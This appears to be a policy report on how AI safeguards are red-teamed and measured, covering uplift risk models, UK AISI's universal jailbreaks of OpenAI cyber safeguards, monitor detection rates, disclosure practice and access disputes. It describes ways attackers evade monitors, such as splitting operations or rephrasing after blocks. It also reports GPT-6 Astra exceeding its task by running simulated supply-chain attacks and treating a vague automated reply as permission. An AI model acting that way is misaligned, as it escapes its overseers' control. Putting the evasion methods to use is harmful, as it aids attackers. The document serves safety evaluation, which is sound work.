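#### Measuring a curve

The red team receives a set of requests that experts consider representative of what an attacker would need. The developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work. Because an imperfect answer can still be useful, the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).

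The result is a curve for each tester, which is much more informative than a single time. Suppose, with invented figures, that two testers each take 20 hours to fulfil 50 requests. One spends 19 hours finding a universal jailbreak and gets all 50 answers in the last hour. The other finds a new jailbreak for every request, fulfilling two or three an hour. Their total times are equal, but the first tester could get another 50 answers almost immediately, while the second would need another 20 hours.

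UK AISI's expert times correspond to the steep part of the first tester's curve, where a universal jailbreak begins to work. They do not measure how many useful answers the testers could get before the jailbreak worked.

#### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues combine these curves with experts' estimates of how attackers behave. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks. For any scenario, the expected annual harm is

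R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt. *p*(*t*) is the chance that a novice who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how likely novices are to spend that much time. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts, including those of people who give up early.

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without its assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference, called the uplift, is the harm that the assistant adds.

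The calculation treats safeguards as a delay to the attacker. Suppose a novice would make *Q* requests per day to an unprotected model, and needs *E*(*r*) days to evade the safeguards for *r* requests. The safeguards then delay the novice's *r*th request from day *r*/*Q* to day *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), but the chance of success after *r* requests stays the same.

For example, a novice who makes 10 requests a day would need 10 days for 100 requests. If each request also needs a new jailbreak that takes a few hours, adding 20 days in total, the novice finishes on day 30. If a universal jailbreak takes one day to find and then works every time, the novice finishes on day 11.

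#### A worked example

A simpler calculation with invented figures shows why effort and risk do not change in proportion. Suppose 100 people want a model's help to make a weapon. Ninety would persist through a 10-minute barrier, but only five through a seven-hour one. For each person who gets through, the model's help raises the chance of success by two percentage points.

With the 10-minute barrier, the expected number of extra successes is 90 × 0.02 = 1.8. With the seven-hour barrier, it is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. A 42-fold increase in effort therefore reduces the extra risk 18-fold.

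The 18-fold fall depends entirely on how many people give up. If 45 of the 100 persisted for seven hours, the expected extra successes would fall only to 0.9, half the original figure. This may be more realistic for determined attackers, because someone prepared to spend weeks on a weapon would not be put off by one extra day. The safeguard could still deter them if work that takes an expert seven hours took a novice months, which is why the lack of a measurement of novice time matters so much.

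Other changes can cancel the benefit without anyone spending less time on jailbreaks:

- If the jailbreak leaks, the barrier may fall back to 10 minutes and the expected extra successes return to 1.8.
- If a more capable model raises each person's chance by 20 points instead of two, the five who persist account for 1.0 expected extra successes, ten times as many as before.
- If the 85 people whom the stronger barrier deters switch to an equally capable model with a 10-minute barrier, the total across both models is again 1.8.

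FAR.AI's leaderboard raises the problem in the last case. The better-protected company could correctly report that its own model added only 0.1 expected successes, yet the public would be no safer.

#### Keeping the estimate current

A risk estimate made before release can become outdated as soon as many more people start attacking the product. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer continue red-teaming, sometimes for months, and allow testers to use jailbreaks they find online. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

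They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless, to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices who obtained the jailbreak still needed time to make progress. That left the developer two months to spare. This result depends on the settings, and a jailbreak that enabled serious harm within days would leave no such margin.

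The method has other weaknesses, several of which its creators acknowledge. They describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes that attackers ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the assistant changes only how long an attempt takes. Many of the other inputs, such as the number of attempts and how long people persist, come from expert judgement because there is little data on would-be mass murderers.

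Developers can handle uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values, but doing so for every input may make the final estimate far too high and lead them to restrict useful products unnecessarily. But to use the model, developers have to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. A company that considers seven hours of expert work sufficient would have to say how many people it expects will give up, and others could then dispute the number.

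The approach works best when an attacker needs many answers over weeks or months, as in the biological cases that OpenAI and Anthropic had in mind. It is much harder to apply if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or if the harm follows too quickly for the developer to repair the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

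## Safeguards against cyber misuse in models released in 2026

Most safeguard results that developers published in 2025 concerned biological weapons. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the classification as a precaution, as OpenAI had described ChatGPT agent's classification in biology. The card also reports how long UK AISI took to defeat the new cyber safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 publications gave no such figure.

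### Attackers and defenders ask for the same help

Security professionals protect systems partly by attacking them. They search code for flaws, write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) to prove a flaw is serious, and take malicious software apart to see how it works. Criminals want help with the same tasks. If someone asks a model to find weaknesses in a web server's code, the correct answer is the same whether they maintain the server or plan to break into it. The difference is whether the server's owner has given permission, and a classifier usually can't tell that from the text.

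Both biology and computer security involve dual-use work, but far more people test computer security for a living than modify viruses. OpenAI sorts cyber requests into three groups. Low-risk dual use includes education and other ordinary security work. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques and automated searches for vulnerabilities, as long as they don't cause damage. Harmful actions include stealing data from other people's systems or deploying malware on them. High-risk dual use is the hardest group to police because it contains much of what professional defenders need.

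OpenAI's test results reflect this difficulty. On deliberately hard examples, the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have flagged, but about three-quarters of its alarms were false. About a third were false in the comparable test of ChatGPT agent's biological monitor, though the tests used different examples, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The GPT-5.6 models, released later in 2026, use the same monitor design for biology and cyber. OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber ones.

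False alarms can delay the discovery of a real attacker because reviewers have to work through them. An attacker may also be able to split an operation into small steps that each look low-risk.

The length of a serious cyberattack helps the defender, because a jailbreak has to keep working throughout. OpenAI expects such an attack with an AI agent to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the safeguards in 99% of exchanges and an attack takes 300 exchanges. If a single block ended the attack, the attacker would finish only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the attacker could rephrase the blocked message and carry on, they would need only about three extra messages. What the system does after a block can therefore matter as much as how often it blocks.

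### Looser safeguards for vetted users

The text of a request rarely proves that the user has permission, so OpenAI also checks who is asking. It launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, anyone who logged in could get high-risk dual-use help, but those who used it often had to verify their identity to keep it. OpenAI also sent some suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its user page *Cyber Safety*.

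Safeguards on later models distinguished more sharply between the public and vetted users. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI stopped switching users to a weaker model and began blocking individual messages. It applied these blocks to unvetted users of services on which it retains no customer data, presumably because its staff could not review those conversations later. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI allowed only vetted users to carry out large-scale automated vulnerability research or develop exploits that chain several flaws.

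OpenAI made the tiers stricter again in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

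OpenAI has also released a model specialised for security work. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI assessed the model as High but below Critical.

Tiered access lets a developer use a strict classifier for the public without blocking defenders, but it also lets attackers target the vetting process. OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious person might pass its checks, or that its identity-verification vendor might fail. Someone could also take over a vetted user's account, which is probably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most cyber-capable models. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and can remove their access if they keep asking for harmful actions. The UK AISI results in OpenAI's system cards concern jailbreaks, so they don't show how hard it is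 to get into the less restricted tier by deception.

### UK AISI's attacks on three OpenAI models

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

| Model | Reported access | Time | Outcome | Fix | Retest by UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early access, with the reasoning monitor active | About 10 hours | Worked on 77.8% of requests within 200 attempts | None reported for this jailbreak | None reported |
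| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's set of malicious requests; other access not described | 6 hours | Worked on every request, including agent tasks | Several updates | Could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 | The monitor's written reasoning, exact policy wording and live classifier labels | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to mitigate those reported | Several rounds, but no reported check of the final fixes |

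#### GPT-5.3-Codex

In the 77.8% score, a request counts as answered if any of 200 attempts succeeded, which is a much easier standard to meet than the best-of-five standard used for the 2024 scores. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a success rate of only 0.75% per attempt would produce this score. The true rate may have been far higher, but OpenAI did not publish a single-attempt score.

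Without a success rate, it is hard to say whether account bans would have stopped the attack. An attacker with a 0.75% success rate would fail more than 130 times for each answer and would probably attract attention, while a 50% success rate would hardly slow the attacker down.

Other red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the same monitor and found six complete ones, or one every 229 hours. Comparing that figure directly with UK AISI's 10 hours would greatly exaggerate UK AISI's advantage. The other testers' jailbreaks had to work consistently on all six test requests, while UK AISI's could fail many times and still count. The other testers also attacked earlier models. But skill clearly made a difference, since OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster and less skilled groups reported none.

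OpenAI concluded that getting past the monitor takes a lot of effort, based on this campaign and a second one that looked for gaps in the monitor's coverage. The 10 hours UK AISI spent on red-teaming make that conclusion harder to accept, at least for expert attackers. OpenAI's case for release also relied on detecting and banning people who got past the monitor, and on quickly fixing jailbreaks that became public.

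US CAISI also had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, but the card describes only capability tests. CAISI's experts used the model to find new software bugs, which they planned to report responsibly.

#### GPT-5.5

The next system card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, reports no government test in its cyber safeguards section. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI developed a better jailbreak than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, and in less time. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several exchanges. The Star was almost certainly describing this work when it reported a six-hour test of OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026.

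OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI tried to check the updated safeguards but could not, because the version it received had a configuration problem. According to the same card, the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other external red-teaming campaigns. This does not establish whether OpenAI fixed UK AISI's jailbreak.

The failed check also received less attention than the model's hacking ability. The Decoder's article *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covers both the jailbreak and the unverified repair, but its headline is only about capability.

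#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI added a new layer of safeguards to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. Classifiers monitor the model's internal calculations while it writes. If they detect patterns that suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. The approach is similar to the probe that Anthropic's researchers developed for Claude.

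UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave its capabilities intact on public benchmarks. OpenAI tried to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI improved the system between rounds, so each new round also tested the improved defences, and the testers got past them every time. This is better evidence than a single test, although it is unclear from the card whether the old jailbreaks had stopped working.

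OpenAI did publish a before-and-after result for an attack of its own. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks automatically, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks:

- With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak.
- With the initial safeguards on, the attack solved 10%.
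- After further mitigations, it solved none.

The test measures completed work rather than mere compliance, and it shows that the repair stopped this attack. The same three numbers for UK AISI's jailbreaks would be useful.

UK AISI succeeded where the fixed attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard failed. OpenAI may have blocked some of UK AISI's methods before FAR.AI ran its test. Neither result shows how long a skilled outsider with ordinary access would need to succeed.

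#### GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's models

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. The tests also leave out the classifiers that protect the public product. They are good evidence that Astra's refusal training had improved, but they do not measure how long an expert would need to defeat the whole system.

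UK AISI's own posts on individual models in 2026 deal mainly with capability or with what models do unprompted. For example, AISI's summary of its post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview describes testing the model on hacking puzzles and multi-step simulated attacks. The hours reported in OpenAI's system cards therefore can't be used to rank OpenAI's cyber safeguards against Anthropic's.

### Comparing the hours with those for biology

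The cyber jailbreaks took 10 and six hours, close to the seven hours needed in 2025 for the better protected of the AI Security Institute's two biological test cases. This suggests that experts found the cyber safeguards of 2026 roughly as hard to break as strong biological safeguards a year earlier. The comparison is loose because the institute did not name the biological model or say what access its testers had, and because definitions of success varied. The GPT-5.3-Codex jailbreak failed on more than a fifth of the requests even with 200 attempts at each, while the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every request.

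The time red-teamers needed to bypass safeguards had risen from minutes to hours in biology, but in cyber it fell from 10 hours to six between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5. It was often still a matter of hours for GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI kept adding defences.

The published times do not show that cyber jailbreaks were becoming harder for experts to find. The new defences may still have helped, since UK AISI had exceptionally deep access to GPT-5.6 and its testers had gained practice, both of which could have shortened the search.

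### Results with the safeguards switched off

Two UK AISI tests of Astra models produced alarming headlines in late 2026. The testers had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse in both tests, so the results don't measure how well those safeguards work.

#### The supply-chain simulations

In September, UK AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The article explains that the attacks were simulated and that the tests ran without classifiers, but its headline omits both facts.

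Attacking those targets was outside Astra's assigned task, so the test measured whether the model would exceed its instructions, not whether a malicious user could get past its safeguards. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this activity, but the 29.2% figure does not measure how often they would.

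#### Zero Energy

In December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section, and UK AISI had not planted a route to it. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

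This is a large increase in capability, even allowing for the disabled safeguards and several other caveats. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, one important Windows defence was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

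Zero Energy shows what an attacker could gain from a jailbreak that left the model's abilities intact. This gives safeguard testers a baseline, as helpful-only models do in biology. To measure how well the public safeguards work, UK AISI would have to run the same exercise with them on and a red team trying to get past them.

The 15.4 hours also matter for account bans. OpenAI's biological safeguards are based on the assumption that an attacker needs weeks or months of help, which gives reviewers time to find the account. If Astra's safeguards took six hours to jailbreak, as GPT-5.5's did, and the jailbreak then kept working for a whole run, an attacker could break into a network like Zero Energy in less than a day, so reviewers would have to find and ban the account within hours.

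## Who gets access and what gets published

UK AISI could run the Zero Energy test on GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI gave it a version of the model before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI plans to try the test on other companies' models. To run it with the safeguards off, UK AISI will need those companies' help, which no British law obliges them to give. In September 2026, UK AISI did not get access to one leading model before its release, and for a few weeks it seemed likely to lose early access to others.

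### The September 2026 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test the model before launch, although it had given comparable American organisations access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies.

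UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had "made clear" at the model's release that no organisation outside the US had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the model was limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad.

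The reason is less certain. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, says that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation. This is consistent with de Zoete's letter, because Anthropic may have told the institute that nobody abroad had the model, but not why.

A possible reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior administration official, speaking anonymously, told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".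 A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

If the policy did apply to every new model, it had not previously stopped UK AISI from getting access before release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a British minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had received Mythos and its sister model Fable before their release. De Zoete and the Cabinet Office both confirmed that UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The American testers may have finished early enough in those cases, or the official may have exaggerated how consistently the government applied the rule.

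On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

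*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the request may well have been in force for longer.

It is hard to say how much the dispute set back safeguard testing. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Much of the protection against misuse therefore came from Anthropic's choice of partners, which a jailbreak test does not examine. A lasting rule that American testers go first would do more damage, because it could use up the time before a release. Suppose a company allows four weeks for government testing and the American review takes three. UK AISI might still find a universal jailbreak in the remaining week, but it would have little time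 for the repeated rounds of attack and repair it carried out with OpenAI in 2025.

### What the agreements promise

UK AISI's arrangements with developers are voluntary, as are the American institute's 2024 memoranda. The governments get an early view of what the companies' products can do and give the companies expert findings about them.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that three more companies, Google, Microsoft and xAI, made agreements with US CAISI in May 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs. The agreements with Google and xAI matter for safeguards because FAR.AI found cheap universal jailbreaks in both companies' models that summer. An agreement lets government testers look for such weaknesses, but the company still decides how much to spend on fixing them.

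Microsoft also made an agreement with UK AISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes working with the two institutes to test its frontier models, assess safeguards, and reduce risks to national security and public safety. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* focuses more on research, including better methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Google DeepMind had already expanded its work with UK AISI through a research memorandum in December 2025. Such a research partnership does not necessarily guarantee early access to each new model.

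#### An unpublished American framework

In the summer of 2026, an executive order gave the US government 60 days to finalize a framework for reviewing advanced models. The deadline passed on 1 August without a public announcement, according to TechCentral.ie. Three days later, officials went through the framework with a group of AI companies and told them the White House would not publish it.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that companies that officials did not brief may stay out of the voluntary reviews because they know too little about them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September prominent organisations on the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework's text. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the framework restricts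 sharing models with allies or lets the testers publish their results.

The order also cast doubt on US CAISI's role. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center was expected to keep evaluating models, but it was unclear whether it could still publish its findings.

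#### How voluntary the arrangements are

For American companies, the meaning of "voluntary" has become ambiguous. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including foreign employees of American companies, from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

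In July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous people, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who get their most powerful models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is "voluntary". Still, a company that had lost the use of two products for weeks would probably find the September request hard to refuse.

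The British government has no comparable power over these companies. In July 2025, an MP asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, and the minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

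### How findings reach the public

Security researchers have an established routine for reporting software flaws, usually called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, the company fixes it, and then one of them publishes a description. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the company has not fixed the flaw.

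The two institutes keep the details of a jailbreak private and report it to the developer, which works on a fix. The developer then largely determines what the public learns. OpenAI's system cards give the hours that UK AISI spent on two cyber jailbreaks, while Anthropic's account of the tests of its classifiers omits the hours.

This arrangement suits the AI Security Institute's stated aims in working with developers, which are to help governments understand AI's risks and to help companies strengthen their systems. The institute can achieve both without telling the public anything about a particular product.

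On 2 September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post on how far the software practice of vulnerability disclosure suits AI. They call a successful attack on a safeguard a "bypass". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they broadly welcomed efforts to have outsiders find bypasses, and thought this could strengthen AI systems much as vulnerability disclosure strengthens software.

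The post suggests good practice for bounties and for disclosure programmes, through which people can report bypasses. Professional Security reports that the suggestions draw on the NCSC's toolkit for software flaws and on UK AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a red-teaming competition run by Gray Swan.

The comparison with software has limits. Users of ordinary software often have to install a fix themselves, so they need a public notice, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT's monitors for everyone at once. A software fix also tends to close a specific hole, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those it had reported. A detailed description of a fixed jailbreak could therefore lead attackers to one that still works.

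Both differences are good reasons to keep the method secret, but not the result. A hospital choosing between two AI products could use the time each took to jailbreak, the category of misuse, and whether the testers had confirmed the fix, and publishing these details would not teach an attacker much.

A publication deadline could apply only to the status of each repair. If UK AISI had a rule to publish that status after 90 days, the public would have known by early November 2025 whether OpenAI had patched the jailbreak that got past all of GPT-5's biological safeguards.

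US disclosure rules may be changing. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. But a jailbreak that a government tester finds before release might not count as an incident.

### Whether dependence on goodwill weakens the tests

Testers who need access to a company's next model have a reason to soften their criticism of its current one. They might publish less than they should, or lose access after publishing damaging findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider UK AISI highly effective, warn that it can no longer take the goodwill of AI companies for granted.

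#### Evidence of lost access

The September dispute showed that access is fragile. When Bloomberg asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The evidence that companies punish critical testers is much weaker. On 4 August 2026, UK AISI published its *Incident Report* on AI agents that had acted against real people and organisations during one of its own tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was among the models involved. Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. The timing is suspicious, but Anthropic kept the model from every organisation outside the US, so retaliation against UK AISI is a poor explanation.

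OpenAI also does not appear to have punished UK AISI for publishing its findings. UK AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks on 28 September, four days after Politico's report, when the institute's access was in serious doubt. OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before that model's release in November.

#### Evidence of restraint

UK AISI publishes unwelcome findings about named models, and it can publish quickly. It released its cyber tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

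Those findings concern what models can do, or what they do unprompted. The institutes have disclosed less about safeguards. They named Claude in their joint test of November 2024, but since then they have mostly left the companies to publish safeguard results, or have withheld the models' names. US CAISI did publish jailbreak results for DeepSeek by name, but it did not need the company's cooperation because anyone could download the models.

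One would expect roughly this pattern if dependence on access discouraged publication, but it could also have other causes. The US government had a political motive to criticise a Chinese company, and a jailbreak for a hosted product needs more careful handling.

Money seems a smaller problem, because taxpayers can replace a company's donation but can't supply its unreleased model. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). That is about a fifth of the project's total of more than £27 million. Computer Weekly lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other backers. The project funds outside research on keeping AI under human control, not the red team. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute itself another £120 million, according to The Straits Times'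 *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

#### The case for trust and secrecy

The argument for the present arrangement is that it produces better tests. In 2025 OpenAI let UK AISI read its monitors' written reasoning, and Anthropic shared a list of known weaknesses. Neither company would be likely to share such material with testers who might publish it. A helpful-only model is also dangerous if someone steals it from the testers. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, is about the security of this kind of access.

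Governments also have secrets to protect. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

Private reporting also protects users while a company fixes a flaw. If US CAISI had published the two flaws in ChatGPT agent before OpenAI fixed them, criminals could have exploited them.

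These are convincing reasons to withhold methods, but OpenAI's conduct shows that publishing results doesn't have to destroy trust. OpenAI published how quickly UK AISI had broken GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber safeguards, then worked with the institute again on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In autumn 2026 it also promised four independent evaluators "deep access" to its systems, along with public reporting, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those evaluators will mainly study whether models act as their developers intend, and it is too early to know how frank they will be in their reports.

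Parliament could examine confidential results on the public's behalf, but one of its committees has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In a letter of 7 September 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had not confirmed his committee's July request until that week, and had then proposed a date when MPs were away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, not safeguards, but secrecy is harder to defend when elected representatives cannot easily question the institute.

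#### What legal powers could add

Farrell argues that the British approach lacks enforcement power, and that the EU could combine such power with expertise like UK AISI's. A right to test models would help UK AISI if a company declined to take part, but would help less if a foreign government blocked access. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the EU's cybersecurity agency received only the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company under US export controls might then have to withdraw the model.

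A law also could not easily compel the weekly meetings and specially built test versions that made the work with OpenAI productive. It could more easily determine what UK AISI publishes. If the law required the institute to report how much expert time each safeguard test took and whether the flaws it found had been fixed, a company could no longer reward the institute for staying quiet. The company could still refuse to take part unless the law also required participation.

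## How a government red team differs from a public bounty

A company can have outsiders attack its safeguards without a government agreement by running a public bounty, and the results can look much better than those of government tests. In one Anthropic bounty, 183 people spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

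Equally strong safeguards could produce both results, because the testers differ in what they can see, how long they work and how skilled they are.

### Anthropic's bounties and its public challenge

Until summer 2024, Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty on models it had already released. It then offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard, the first prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic ran the new programme with HackerOne, a company that organises bounties.

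About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. The invitees included university professors, contractors who attack language models for a living, and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and had at least three blocked.

Participants had to use a single jailbreak to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points on a rubric as a typical answer from a helpful-only model. For most of the programme, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed and try once more. Anthropic also described the system's architecture to them.

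Participants worked an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate comes from usage logs, adjusted using participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high. None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report had answers to more than five. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

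One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a defeat of the classifier. That is fair in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would benefit whichever part of the system failed.

The bounty also tested a prototype that refused too many legitimate requests for Anthropic to sell it.

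#### The February 2025 challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a demonstration version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. This version probably used the newer classifiers, which refused far fewer legitimate requests. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get all eight questions answered and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

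Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. In its chart, 339 is the number who passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out people who failed it.

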